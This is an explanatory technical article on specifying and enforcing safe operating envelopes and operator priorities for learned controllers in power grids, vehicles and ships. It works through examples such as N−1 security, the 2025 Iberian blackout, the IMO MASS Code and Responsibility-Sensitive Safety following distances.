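# Safety envelopes and operator priorities for learned controllers in energy and transport

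## What does it mean to constrain a learned controller?

A controller is the part of a machine or network that determines what it does next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand as rules and equations. A learned controller is one whose behaviour they instead fit to data or a simulation. People who run power grids and railways now use learned controllers for advice, and in some vehicles and industrial plants these controllers act without human approval.

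Constraining a learned controller means setting limits it may not cross, whatever the gain, and setting the order in which it sacrifices objectives when it cannot meet them all. Engineers already did both for hand-written controllers, where they can usually point to the line of code that sets a limit. A trained neural network has no such line, because its behavior depends on a large number of fitted weights.

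### The control loop

Every controller, human or machine, repeats three steps: measure, decide, act.

When a power line carries more current than its rating allows, the metal heats up and expands. If this goes on too long, an automatic device disconnects the line, which pushes its load onto the neighbouring lines. Sensors measure the current, and before the line disconnects, a person or an automated system has to choose a remedy: switch the grid so that power takes another path, shift production from one power station to another, limit consumption, or use a battery. After the remedy is applied, the sensors measure again. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues give each such decision a deadline, the "last time to decide", which is the moment when the action must have taken effect minus the time the action needs. For example, if the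 line will disconnect in twenty minutes and the power station needs fifteen to change its output, five minutes remain to decide.

In an automated car the same loop runs in a fraction of a second. Cameras and radar take measurements, software turns them into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner picks a path, and the brakes act. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information can be lost or changed each time one part of this chain passes it to the next. A vision model may be only fairly sure that a shape is a pedestrian, while the planner receives the label "pedestrian" without that uncertainty, or nothing at all. Good test scores for the vision model therefore do not establish that the whole car stays within its limits.

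### Policy, reward and the trouble with averages

A policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. In a learned controller the policy is usually a neural network: measurements go in, an action comes out. Reinforcement learning is a way of fitting that network by trial and error, mostly in simulation. After each action the simulator returns a number, the reward, which designers choose so that it is high when things go well. The training procedure adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible over time. Formally it maximises the expected value of the return

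G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the difficulty comes from using expected reward, because an expected value is an average over everything that might happen. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives a toy example in which a vehicle can take a direct route of 8 steps through three hazardous cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1, or a safe detour of 26 steps. The direct route ends in a crash with probability 1 − 0.9³, about 27%, but its expected reward is 20.4, against 14 for the detour. A controller that maximises expected reward therefore takes the direct route, which is the correct choice by the standard its designers gave it.

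Testing would quickly reveal a crash rate of 27%, but failures in rare states are harder to detect. Suppose a dangerous grid condition occurs once in 100,000 decisions, and mishandling it loses 1,000 points. Averaged over all decisions, the loss is 0.01 points each. A policy that mishandles the condition every time but scores 0.02 points more on each ordinary decision therefore has a better average than one that handles it correctly. A run of a million decisions would also contain only about ten examples of the condition, which is very little for a network to learn from. A high average reward is therefore good evidence of how a policy performs in ordinary conditions, but it provides almost no evidence of how the policy handles rare, dangerous ones.

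One option is to maximise something other than the average. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, warns that policies trained on expected return can do well on average and still be "highly unreliable in practice". One alternative it describes is the average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth of all runs. In the toy example, the worst tenth of runs on the direct route are all crashes, so the detour scores better. This helps, but the measure is still a statistic about whole runs, so it does not put any particular state off limits.

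### Envelope and priority

The safe operating envelope constrains a learned controller to the set of system states and actions within which the responsible body accepts operation as safe. The envelope also includes any durations for which that body permits an exceedance.

Some limits on a controller depend on duration. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires European grid operators to set current limits that include "transitory admissible overloads", which it defines as temporary overloads that do no physical damage as long as they stay within the set thresholds and duration. For example, a line might be allowed to run at 110% of its rating for a quarter of an hour. A controller that has to respect such a limit must track how long the overload has lasted as well as the current. The envelope can also cover failures that have not happened. Under the regulation, a grid is in its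 normal state only if it would also stay within limits after any one failure on an agreed list, once the available remedies have taken effect. Engineers call the underlying requirement N−1 security.

An operational priority is an operator's ranking of what to protect first when it isn't possible to protect everything. It ranks the actions that remain after the envelope has ruled others out, or the losses that nobody can avoid.

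Air traffic control, where the controllers are people, keeps safety limits separate from operational priorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's instructions to controllers, *Chapter 2. General Control*, put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts first. A separate paragraph, titled "Operational Priority", covers which aircraft go ahead of others. The default is first come, first served. An aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others, and air ambulances and search-and-rescue flights, among others, get priority handling "without compromising safety". If an air ambulance and an airliner are approaching the same runway, the controller may send the airliner around so that the ambulance lands first, but may not bring the two closer together than the minimum distance to save the ambulance two minutes.

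The European grid regulation has the same structure. When operators choose among remedies for a grid problem, they must prefer those that leave the most capacity for trade between market zones, "while satisfying all operational security limits". The preference for trade capacity therefore applies only among remedies that respect the limits.

Sometimes every available option involves a loss. The regulation's list of permitted remedies includes load-shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, but does not rank the customers. If a city district, a hospital and an aluminium smelter are all connected to an overloaded part of the grid, the limit on the line means that some load must be disconnected, but it doesn't determine whose. That ranking has to come from another source, and unless someone writes it into the controller, the controller will choose whichever disconnection scores best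 on its reward.

Confusing the safety envelope with operator priorities causes two problems. If designers treat a line limit as just another preference, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh it. Treating every preference as a limit ("no customer ever loses supply") leaves the controller with no permitted action when it must shed load, and its behavior then becomes unpredictable.

Safety envelopes can have exceptions. The FAA order lets air traffic controllers deviate from its procedures and minima when necessary to assist an aircraft that has declared an emergency. But the FAA set both the limits and the exception, and it wrote the exception in advance for a stated case. That is very different from a learned controller deciding for itself, during operation, that a violation would be worth it.

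### Where the limit sits

Designers can limit a learned controller from the inside, by shaping its reward or training, or from the outside, by having another component or a person check its actions.

The usual inside method is a penalty. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a paper on switching grid connections by reinforcement learning, gives a clear version. Training minimises

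J = J_op + κ·J_safe

where J_op is the operating objective, J_safe is a cumulative safety measure built from the grid's limits, and κ is a weight that designers choose. There is a sensible reason for writing it this way. Early in training, almost anything the controller tries may break some limit, and a bare verdict of "infeasible" gives no hint about which direction would be better. A sum of two terms does give a direction.

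But a weighted penalty still lets the controller trade safety for savings. With κ = 5, an action that saves 12 units of operating cost and adds 2 units to the safety term is worth taking, because the penalty is only 10. Raising κ increases the saving needed to offset the penalty but does not prohibit the action. A trained network also only approximates the best policy, probably least well in states it has seldom encountered. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of methods for controlling heating and ventilation, notes that penalties give no hard guarantee at each decision, even when combined with ending a training run early if it goes wrong. A hard constraint is a limit that the controller may not break, whatever the gain on another objective.

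Whoever picks the weight κ decides how much overload a given saving is worth. This authority is easy to miss because κ looks like a technical setting. In practice, the person who picks it may well be a machine-learning engineer tuning a training run rather than the grid operator responsible for the line.

A limit can also sit outside the controller, where whether it holds does not depend on how well training went. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) trains its policy on reward alone, with no direct information about violations. A separate "shield" then simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. This separation is meant to let the network learn strategy without having to memorise constraints. Other outside limits include an interlock (a simple device that physically blocks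 a forbidden action), a backup controller that takes over, and a human who has to approve. A safety filter such as the shield is still only as good as the model it uses to predict the next state.

Constraints inside the controller are mostly soft and those outside it mostly hard, but *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a continuum. Some filters outside the controller are still partly soft because they enforce a limit strictly when a safe action exists and fall back on a penalty when none does. The review recommends hard limits only where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision between vehicles or a breach of voltage limits. Hard limits require accurate models, and their caution reduces performance somewhat. Soft limits suit exploration in simulation, preferences, and lapses from which the system can recover, such as slightly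 exceeding a speed limit. The review recommends using penalties during training and hard filters during operation. That seems right, as long as nobody counts the penalty as part of the safety guarantee.

### Advice and direct control

A learned controller can also recommend actions without taking them. GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a transmission system operator (the company that runs a high-voltage grid), proposes sets of actions to manage congestion up to a day ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as leaving every action to the operators. A car's braking system, at the other extreme, has to act without waiting for human approval. There are several levels of human authority between these two.

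The outside limit depends on whether the software advises or acts directly. When it advises, a person is the last check and can apply knowledge the software lacks. Mussi and colleagues give the example of railway dispatchers who check the software's proposed timetables against operational priorities that nobody has built into it. When the software has direct control, the check has to be in place before it acts, because afterwards may be too late. The US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies make the same distinction for industrial plant in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, announced by the NSA (2025). Operators can feed a passive system's recommendations into their existing procedures for approving changes, but with an active system, problems "can escalate before operators become aware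 of them".

A controller that only advises can still cause harm. An operator who trusts a recommendation too much may skip the manual step that would have relieved a congested line, and Mussi and colleagues warn that widespread outages could follow. The safety envelope should be the same whether the controller advises or acts. Mussi and colleagues treat it as a property of the work environment, set by physics and purpose, that initially applies whether a human or a machine is acting.

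### Who sets the limits

The answer varies by sector, and it is rarely the people who train the controller.

On European grids, the regulation sets standard voltage ranges and the kinds of limit that must exist, and each transmission system operator then specifies the limits for every element of its own network. Neighbouring operators must agree on common limits for the lines that connect their grids. In US airspace, the regulator sets the minimum distances between aircraft and air traffic controllers apply them. Manufacturers of automated road vehicles decide much more themselves. They define the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, and regulators set requirements around that choice. On a railway, the infrastructure manager typically sets the permitted speed for each stretch of track. For industrial plant,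 guidance from CISA and its partners says that owners and operators should establish safe operating bounds, and that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm.

Whichever body is in charge, constraining a learned controller involves the same steps: specify, test, enforce, rank, oversee, monitor. The body specifies the envelope first because the tests need limits to check against. Tests before service cover a finite number of situations, so something must also enforce the envelope while the controller runs. In the scheme of Zheng and colleagues, the tests also supply the failure modes and thresholds needed for enforcement. Enforcement usually leaves many actions open, and in bad conditions all of them may be harmful, so the controller needs a ranking to choose among them. People oversee the controller because no envelope or ranking covers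 everything, and they monitor it because plants change and models drift away from the conditions of their tests. When an element of a European grid changes, its operator has to validate the limits again and repeat the process.

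## How is a safe operating envelope specified for a power system?

Grid operators build the envelope from four limits. They cap the heating of lines and transformers, keep voltage within a band at every connection point, keep frequency within a band across the system, and hold power flows below the level at which generators would fall out of step. Exceeding each limit causes a different problem, and depending on the limit, an exceedance may be allowed for up to an hour or not at all. Operators then add the N−1 requirement, which often restricts a controller more than the four limits do.

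### Thermal limits

The heat produced in a conductor is roughly proportional to the square of the current. A hot overhead line sags towards the trees or roads beneath it and can arc to the ground. Prolonged overheating also permanently weakens the metal. In a transformer, heat ages the insulation.

Metal takes time to warm up, which is why operators can tolerate an overload for a while. As a simplified example, suppose a line may run 50 °C hotter than the air, reaches exactly that at its rated current, and has a thermal time constant τ of 10 minutes. When the current steps from one level to another, the temperature rise θ follows

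θ(t) = θ_end − (θ_end − θ_start)·e^(−t/τ)

At 70% of its rating, the line is 0.7² × 50 = 24.5 °C hotter than the air. If the current jumps to 105%, the difference rises towards 55 °C and passes 50 °C after about 18 minutes. After a jump to 120%, it passes 50 °C in about 8 minutes. If the line was already at 95% before the jump to 105%, it takes less than 7 minutes. The permitted duration therefore depends on how hot the line was beforehand.

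### Voltage limits

Voltage that is too high breaks down insulation and overheats transformers. When the voltage is too low, motors stall and lines must carry more current to deliver the same power, which lowers the voltage further and can make it collapse.

On the 400 kV grids of continental Europe, the normal band ends at 105% of nominal voltage, or 420 kV. European connection rules require large power stations to stay connected at voltages between 105% and 110% for a period of 20 to 60 minutes, set by each national operator. The European Commission's grid regulation, the System Operation Guideline, also allows operators to use wider bands for limited times, but only if the affected distribution companies and power stations agree. The regulation makes an exception for Spain, whose operator may count voltages up to 108.75% of nominal (435 kV on a 400 kV grid) as normal if it requires power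 stations to stay connected indefinitely at those voltages.

Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in equipment, delivering no net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power themselves, so they tend to raise the voltage.

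### Frequency limits

Frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. In Europe, the large generators turn in step at 50 Hz. When consumption exceeds generation, the rotating machines lose kinetic energy and slow down together. Far below 50 Hz, turbine blades can vibrate until they crack, so power stations disconnect to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage.

In continental Europe, frequency should normally stay within 0.05 Hz of nominal. The system enters a state of alert if frequency stays outside that band for more than 15 minutes, or more than 0.1 Hz from nominal for more than 5 minutes. A steady deviation above 0.2 Hz counts as an emergency. Automatic disconnection of customers begins at 49 Hz. Power stations must stay connected for at least half an hour between 47.5 and 48.5 Hz, and may disconnect below 47.5 Hz.

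The whole interconnected system shares one frequency, unlike a line limit, which applies to a single line. Thousands of controllers affect that frequency, and no single one is responsible for it. Continental Europe handles this by keeping enough reserve to absorb the sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

### Stability limits

Under stability limits, the regulation's definitions on EUR-Lex group three conditions: generators stay in step with each other, voltages stay acceptable after a disturbance, and frequency does too. The need to stay in step is the one that limits power flow over long distances. Ignoring losses, the power P that flows between two ends of a line is

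P = (V₁V₂ / X)·sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the angle by which generators at the sending end run ahead of those at the receiving end. With 400 kV at both ends and a reactance of 80 ohms, the flow can never exceed 2,000 MW, which it reaches at 90°. Past that point a larger angle carries less power. The sending generators can't get rid of their output, so they speed up, the angle grows further, and within a second or so the two sides lose synchronism. Operators stay well below the peak because a short circuit can swing the angle by tens of degrees. If they allowed 30° here, the line would have a stability limit of 1,000 MW even if its metal could carry 1,500.

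No sensor measures this limit directly, so engineers simulate disturbances in advance and use the results to set a permitted flow for the grid conditions they studied. *Machine Learning Solutions for a Stable Grid Recovery* (Verzi, Guttromson and Sorensen, 2022) considers a grid that lands far outside those conditions, where operators know neither how much margin remains nor which steps lead safely back. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, trained reinforcement-learning agents to find a safe path back on a small model with three generators. They sorted the model's states into feasible, penalised and failed, using bus voltage, line flow and two tests of stability, and the agents had to reach the feasible region while continuing to serve load. The model has only three control dimensions, far fewer than a real grid, and the researchers left larger models to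 further work. But the study does show that an envelope must label every state, including penalised and failed ones, before a learned controller can use it.

### N−1 security

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each rated at 500 MW, together carry 1,050 MW. Each carries 350 MW, or 70% of its rating, and all the control room readings look normal. But if one line fails, the other two must carry 525 MW each, or 105% of their rating. The original state is therefore outside the safe envelope, which limits the three lines to a total of 1,000 MW, the most that any two of them can carry.

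On a meshed grid the lost flow does not divide so evenly. Engineers describe the division with line outage distribution factors. The factor L(l,k) is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when k disconnects. N−1 security for thermal limits then requires

|F(l) + L(l,k)·F(k)| ≤ F_max(l)

for every listed line k that might fail and every line l that remains. F(l) and F(k) are the flows before the failure, and F_max(l) is the limit that applies to line l afterwards. The factors come from the grid's layout:

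L(l,k) = p(l,k) / (1 − p(k,k))

where p(l,k) is the share that would flow over line l if someone sent a little extra power from one end of line k to the other. With three identical lines every such share is 1/3, so the factor is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and 350 + ½ × 350 gives 525 MW again. A grid of 1,000 lines needs about a million of these checks, but each one is a multiplication and an addition. The method is a linear approximation that leaves out reactive power, so operators need fuller simulations to find out whether voltage and stability would also survive each failure.

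F_max(l) may include a temporary overload. If the two remaining lines can run at 105% for 18 minutes, and the operator has a remedy ready that removes 50 MW within that time, the 1,050 MW state can still qualify as secure. Whether a flow lies inside the envelope therefore depends partly on which remedies are available that day. A learned controller that uses a battery's charge to save money may push the grid out of its envelope without changing the flow on any line.

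N−1 also covers only one failure at a time. After a line is lost, the operator has to restore enough margin to survive another loss. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a case where there was no time to do so. The expert panel it cites traced the incident to a broken wire that took out a 400 kV line. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and overloads grew. An overloaded 220 kV line disconnected, the two remaining connection points followed, and the area became an electrical island with far more load than generation. Automatic load-shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed.

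### System states and the American limits

The System Operation Guideline uses these conditions to define five states, which indicate to operators how serious a situation is. Each operator must determine the current state in real time and check possible failures at least every 15 minutes.

The normal state requires N−1 security and sufficient reserves. The alert state applies when everything is still within limits but at least one listed failure would cause a violation that no remedy could fix. Three lines carrying 1,050 MW are in this state if the operator has no remedy. The alert state also applies when reserves are more than 20% short for over 30 minutes and the shortfall cannot be made up.

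The emergency state begins when any limit is violated or when the operator has to activate part of its defence plan, the set of last-resort measures that includes automatic load-shedding. It also begins if essential control-room tools are unavailable for more than 30 minutes, regardless of power flows. Under the regulation, these include tools for security analysis. If an operator relied on a learned system for that analysis and had no substitute, a software outage longer than that could by itself put the grid into the emergency state.

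A power system is in the blackout state when an operator's area has lost more than half of its demand or has had no voltage for at least three minutes. It is in the restoration state while operators work to restore operation after an emergency or a blackout.

North American rules start from the limits instead. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards, uses the term system operating limits for the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators must observe before and after a failure. Some of these are also interconnection reliability operating limits, which means that exceeding them could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. Each of these has a maximum time for which it may be exceeded, and NERC allows no more than 30 minutes. An overload that would damage only a single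 transformer also exceeds a system operating limit, but it does not have that deadline. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) describes monitoring both kinds of limit as a task for the transmission operator and for the reliability coordinator, who oversees a wider region.

Training a learned controller only to avoid violations does not teach it which violations can spread. The American classification contains that information and the European system states contain a version of it, so designers can use these instead of relying on their own judgement.

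### Dynamic operating envelopes

Most devices on a grid sit behind the meter of a home or business, where nobody can calculate flows after a line failure, so the distribution company has to translate the network's limits into limits that a battery or solar inverter can follow. Australia, where rooftop solar is very common, has gone furthest with this. A dynamic operating envelope there sets the most power that one connection may import and the most it may export during one interval, often five minutes.

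The older practice was to give every household one fixed export limit, low enough for the worst hour of the year, such as a sunny spring noon when few people are using power. At all other times, this limit wastes capacity. SA Power Networks, the distribution company in South Australia, offers new solar customers a choice between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a flexible one that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW. If a flexible connection loses contact with the company, its export limit drops to 1.5 kW.

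To compute the envelopes, the company first estimates consumption and solar output for the coming interval. It runs these estimates through an electrical model of the local network and searches for the largest exports that keep every voltage and transformer load within limits. Then it divides this export capacity among the customers and sends each one its limits.

Physics does not determine how export capacity should be divided among houses. Suppose the voltage at the far end of a street can rise by 9 volts before it reaches the limit. Each kilowatt exported by a house at the far end raises it by 1 volt, and each kilowatt from a house halfway along raises it by half a volt. Equal limits would be 6 kW each, for a total of 12 kW. If the company wants the greatest total and no house may exceed 10 kW, the nearer house gets 10 kW and the farther one gets 4 kW, for a total of 14 kW. The total is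 2 kW higher, but the farther house can export 2 kW less than it could under equal limits. Both divisions are safe, so choosing between them is a matter of operational priority, even though the choice is made while calculating a safety limit.

In this example, any export below the limits is also safe. That is not always true on real streets, many of which have three-phase supply. Exports on one phase can lower the voltage on another, so a household that exports less than expected can raise a neighbour's voltage. The company then has to compute smaller envelopes that are safe for every combination of behaviour within them.

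### When every controller stays within its own limits

Limits specified for one controller at a time do not bound what the controllers do together. Suppose the three parallel lines carry 850 MW, which is 150 MW below their secure limit. Two controllers each check a transaction that would add 100 MW, and each calculates a total of 950 MW, which is within the limit. Both go ahead, and the lines carry 1,050 MW, which is 50 MW over the limit. A safety filter on each controller would have allowed both actions, because each filter evaluates its own controller's action as if everything else stayed the same.

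Dynamic operating envelopes avoid this by dividing the available capacity in advance. If each of the two controllers gets 75 MW, they cannot overload the lines however they use their shares. But capacity goes unused whenever one of them doesn't need its full share, and someone needs a model of the whole network. Controllers can also cause harm jointly even when each stays within its limits.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in a simulated electricity market. Their working paper for the American research organisation RAND, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapts an existing model with two kinds of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much load to serve. All of them pay a penalty when total production and consumption differ. The researchers tracked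 one number, social welfare, which is the benefit of the power consumed minus both the cost of generating it and the penalty. Its best value is close to zero.

At each step the model selects one operator at random to reconsider its decision. The operator picks action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff of the action, the sum runs over every action a′ on the operator's menu, and T determines how strongly the choice favours the best one. Good actions are likely, but an operator occasionally takes a bad one.

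Tapia and colleagues then gave some operators one of four "AI" advantages, each tested separately: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, fewer communication failures, or a stronger tendency to pick the best action. They varied the number of AI-enabled operators from one to about a dozen of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting. Only the wider choice caused problems. It let AI-enabled operators switch to any action, while ordinary operators could move only to actions close to their current one. With one or three AI-enabled operators of each type, welfare rose to an average of roughly −15,000. With six or more, a growing number of runs fell towards around −4.5 million, a level the researchers had already found in their version of the original model. No run in that version recovered after settling there.

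Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mistakes. An ordinary operator moves only a little, so the next operator can correct a bad move, but an AI-enabled operator can make a bad move so large that the next one may be unable to correct it. When the researchers restricted AI-enabled operators to nearby actions, the runs settled at about −970,000, which is worse than the result with a few unrestricted AI operators but avoids the collapse.

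The paper is weak evidence of how real grids would behave. It has not been formally peer reviewed, its authors could not fully reproduce the original model's results, and the simulation has no transmission lines that can overload. The "AI" in it learns nothing and is only a longer list of options. In the original model every operator has the full list, and the same drop occurs without any AI, so the cause appears to be large, uncoordinated moves. RAND's summary for general readers describes simulations of "a working power grid", which makes the result sound closer to practice than it is. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests that a controller's envelope should limit how far the controller may move in one step, as well as where it may end up.

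### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the official investigation by 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres. They found no single cause and called the collapse the first European blackout driven by rising voltage.

The voltage limits were part of the problem. The panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), give the upper limit on the 400 kV grid as 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain, where the regulator confirmed that voltages may occasionally be that high. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. This left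 a margin of zero or 5 kV between a voltage that the grid operator accepted and one at which power stations could disconnect, whereas a 420 kV limit would have left 15 or 20 kV. Some plants had protection settings below even the required thresholds, and some tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass.

Many renewable plants also ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. A plant producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) would absorb only 10 Mvar after cutting its output to 50 MW, regardless of voltage. When output fell, the lower absorption pushed voltage up.

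In the half hour before the collapse, operators in Spain and France damped two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These measures left the lines carrying less power, and voltages rose, though they were still below 420 kV at 12:32. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power as a result. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces within the following two seconds. Each loss removed reactive absorption, which raised the voltage and caused further disconnections. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

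The Spanish grid has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage, but people switched them by hand. ENTSO-E's slides show about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled voltages down, and had no time to reconnect them.

Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reported that automatic load-shedding, the last line of defence, began when frequency fell to 48 Hz. The panel found that the scheme worked as designed, according to Power Magazine. But load-shedding disconnects customers to make up for missing generation, and the missing generation was a symptom of another problem. The plants that tripped had been producing a little over 2.5 GW, less than the 3 GW for which continental Europe holds reserves. The panel's simulations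 indicate that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade, and that more rotating mass would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

The panel's published cause tree lists no learned controller as a cause, and none of its recommendations concerns one. The equipment that failed followed fixed settings or required a human decision. This doesn't rule out trained software running somewhere on the peninsula, because the panel could not explain every disconnection of small wind and solar units, but its findings don't depend on whether any was running.

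A learned voltage controller would have faced the same difficulty. It could have kept to a hard limit of 435 kV while power stations disconnected. The usable envelope ends at the voltage where the first important piece of equipment disconnects, and that voltage depends on settings in hundreds of plants that the grid operator does not own. There had been warnings in Spain. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, describes repeated violations of voltage limits and frequent disconnections on overvoltage, which it treats as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control.

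The panel recommended that Spain keep strictly to the 420 kV limit, that grid operators check whether plants' protection settings match what the system needs, and that reactors switch automatically. It also recommended smoothing rapid changes in generators' output. This is a limit on step size similar to the one the RAND simulations suggest, but the panel based it on a real collapse. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

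## How is a safe operating envelope specified for vehicles, trains, aircraft and ships?

Unlike a power grid, a vehicle moves and can leave the conditions its designers planned for, so its envelope needs two kinds of limit. The operational design domain defines where and when the system may operate. Movement limits cover how the vehicle behaves while operating, such as how much distance it must keep, how fast it may go and, for an aircraft, how steeply it may bank. For example, an automated car whose designers excluded snow is outside its envelope when it is snowing, even if it keeps the right distance from the car in front.

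A controller can usually correct a breach of a movement limit itself, for example by braking when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. It can't change external conditions such as snow, so designers have to decide in advance what the car does when it leaves its design domain.

### Writing down a design domain

A usable design domain is a list of conditions that the system can check. A car maker might restrict a motorway system to roads with a central barrier, speeds up to 110 km/h, visibility above 150 metres and temperatures above 3 °C. "Good weather" would not work as a condition because no sensor measures it. Even precise conditions can be hard to check. The map that shows the barrier may be out of date, and fog that obscures a camera's view can also prevent the software from recognising the fog.

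The MASS Code (for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships) is an international text on how to write a design domain for ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in May 2026 and describes it as the first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The Code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, and IMO invites governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. According to the trade news site gCaptain, IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030. Under IMO's road map, that version would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

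The Code gives each system on the ship, such as the collision-avoidware software, its own operational design domain. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which, despite its name, is mostly a design domain too. It states the geographic area, the weather and traffic the ship can handle, the communications coverage it needs, and which tasks people and software each perform. IMO's template suggests limits on wind speed, sea state, visibility, water depth and current. Its example of a traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles.

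The company seeking approval for a ship proposes the numerical limits of the ship's operating envelope, and the flag state's maritime administration decides whether to accept them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does not set these limits, so two ships with identical software could have different envelopes.

The operational envelope must also cover failures that designers can reasonably foresee. If a ship can sail through fog with two working radars but needs clear weather with only one, its envelope must state both conditions. The reasoning resembles N−1 security on the grid, although the Code doesn't require the ship to carry on as before after every single failure.

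### Leaving the design domain

Under the MASS Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is still within its design domain. Suppose fog reduces visibility to one nautical mile, and the ship's camera system needs two. If radar still lets the ship sail safely within its operational envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue. If the radar then fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and has to enter a predefined "fallback state", for example by slowing down and holding its position. If an engine failure prevents this, its operators activate a contingency plan, such as calling a tug. The Code defines a ship as being in an "unsafe state" if a failure has put it outside its envelope and it has not reached a fallback state.

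The Code doesn't prescribe a particular fallback, which makes sense because a ship that stops in open water may be harmless, while one that stops in a narrow channel blocks other traffic or drifts aground. Designers must define the conditions for entering and leaving each fallback state, be able to test the response, and show that the state does not create an intolerable risk. The ship must notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. Depending on the risk assessment, it may need more than one independent fallback available at all times.

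In a passage on redundancy, the Code uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which its definitions treat as a degraded state. IMO should settle which it means before the Code becomes mandatory, because a ship may continue its voyage in a degraded state but may not simply do so once it has left its envelope.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Usually the car stops, on the hard shoulder if possible.

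### How closely a car may follow

A car needs limits on how it moves within its design domain. The best-known formal proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology and so has a commercial interest in which safety model regulators accept.

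No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop them from hitting it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident, provided that others behave within stated assumptions.

One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. To turn this into a distance, RSS considers a bad but plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but less hard than the front car. The minimum gap is

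d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a_accel is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time. The rear car promises to brake at a_min,brake or harder, and assumes that the front car brakes no harder than a_max,brake.

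Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

- The rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the response time.
- Accelerating adds ½ × 3 × 0.5², or about 0.4 metres, and brings its speed to 21.5 m/s.
- If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 21.5² / 8, or 57.8 metres, to stop.
- The front car travels 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops, and the formula subtracts this.

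The minimum gap is about 43 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap to about 24 metres.

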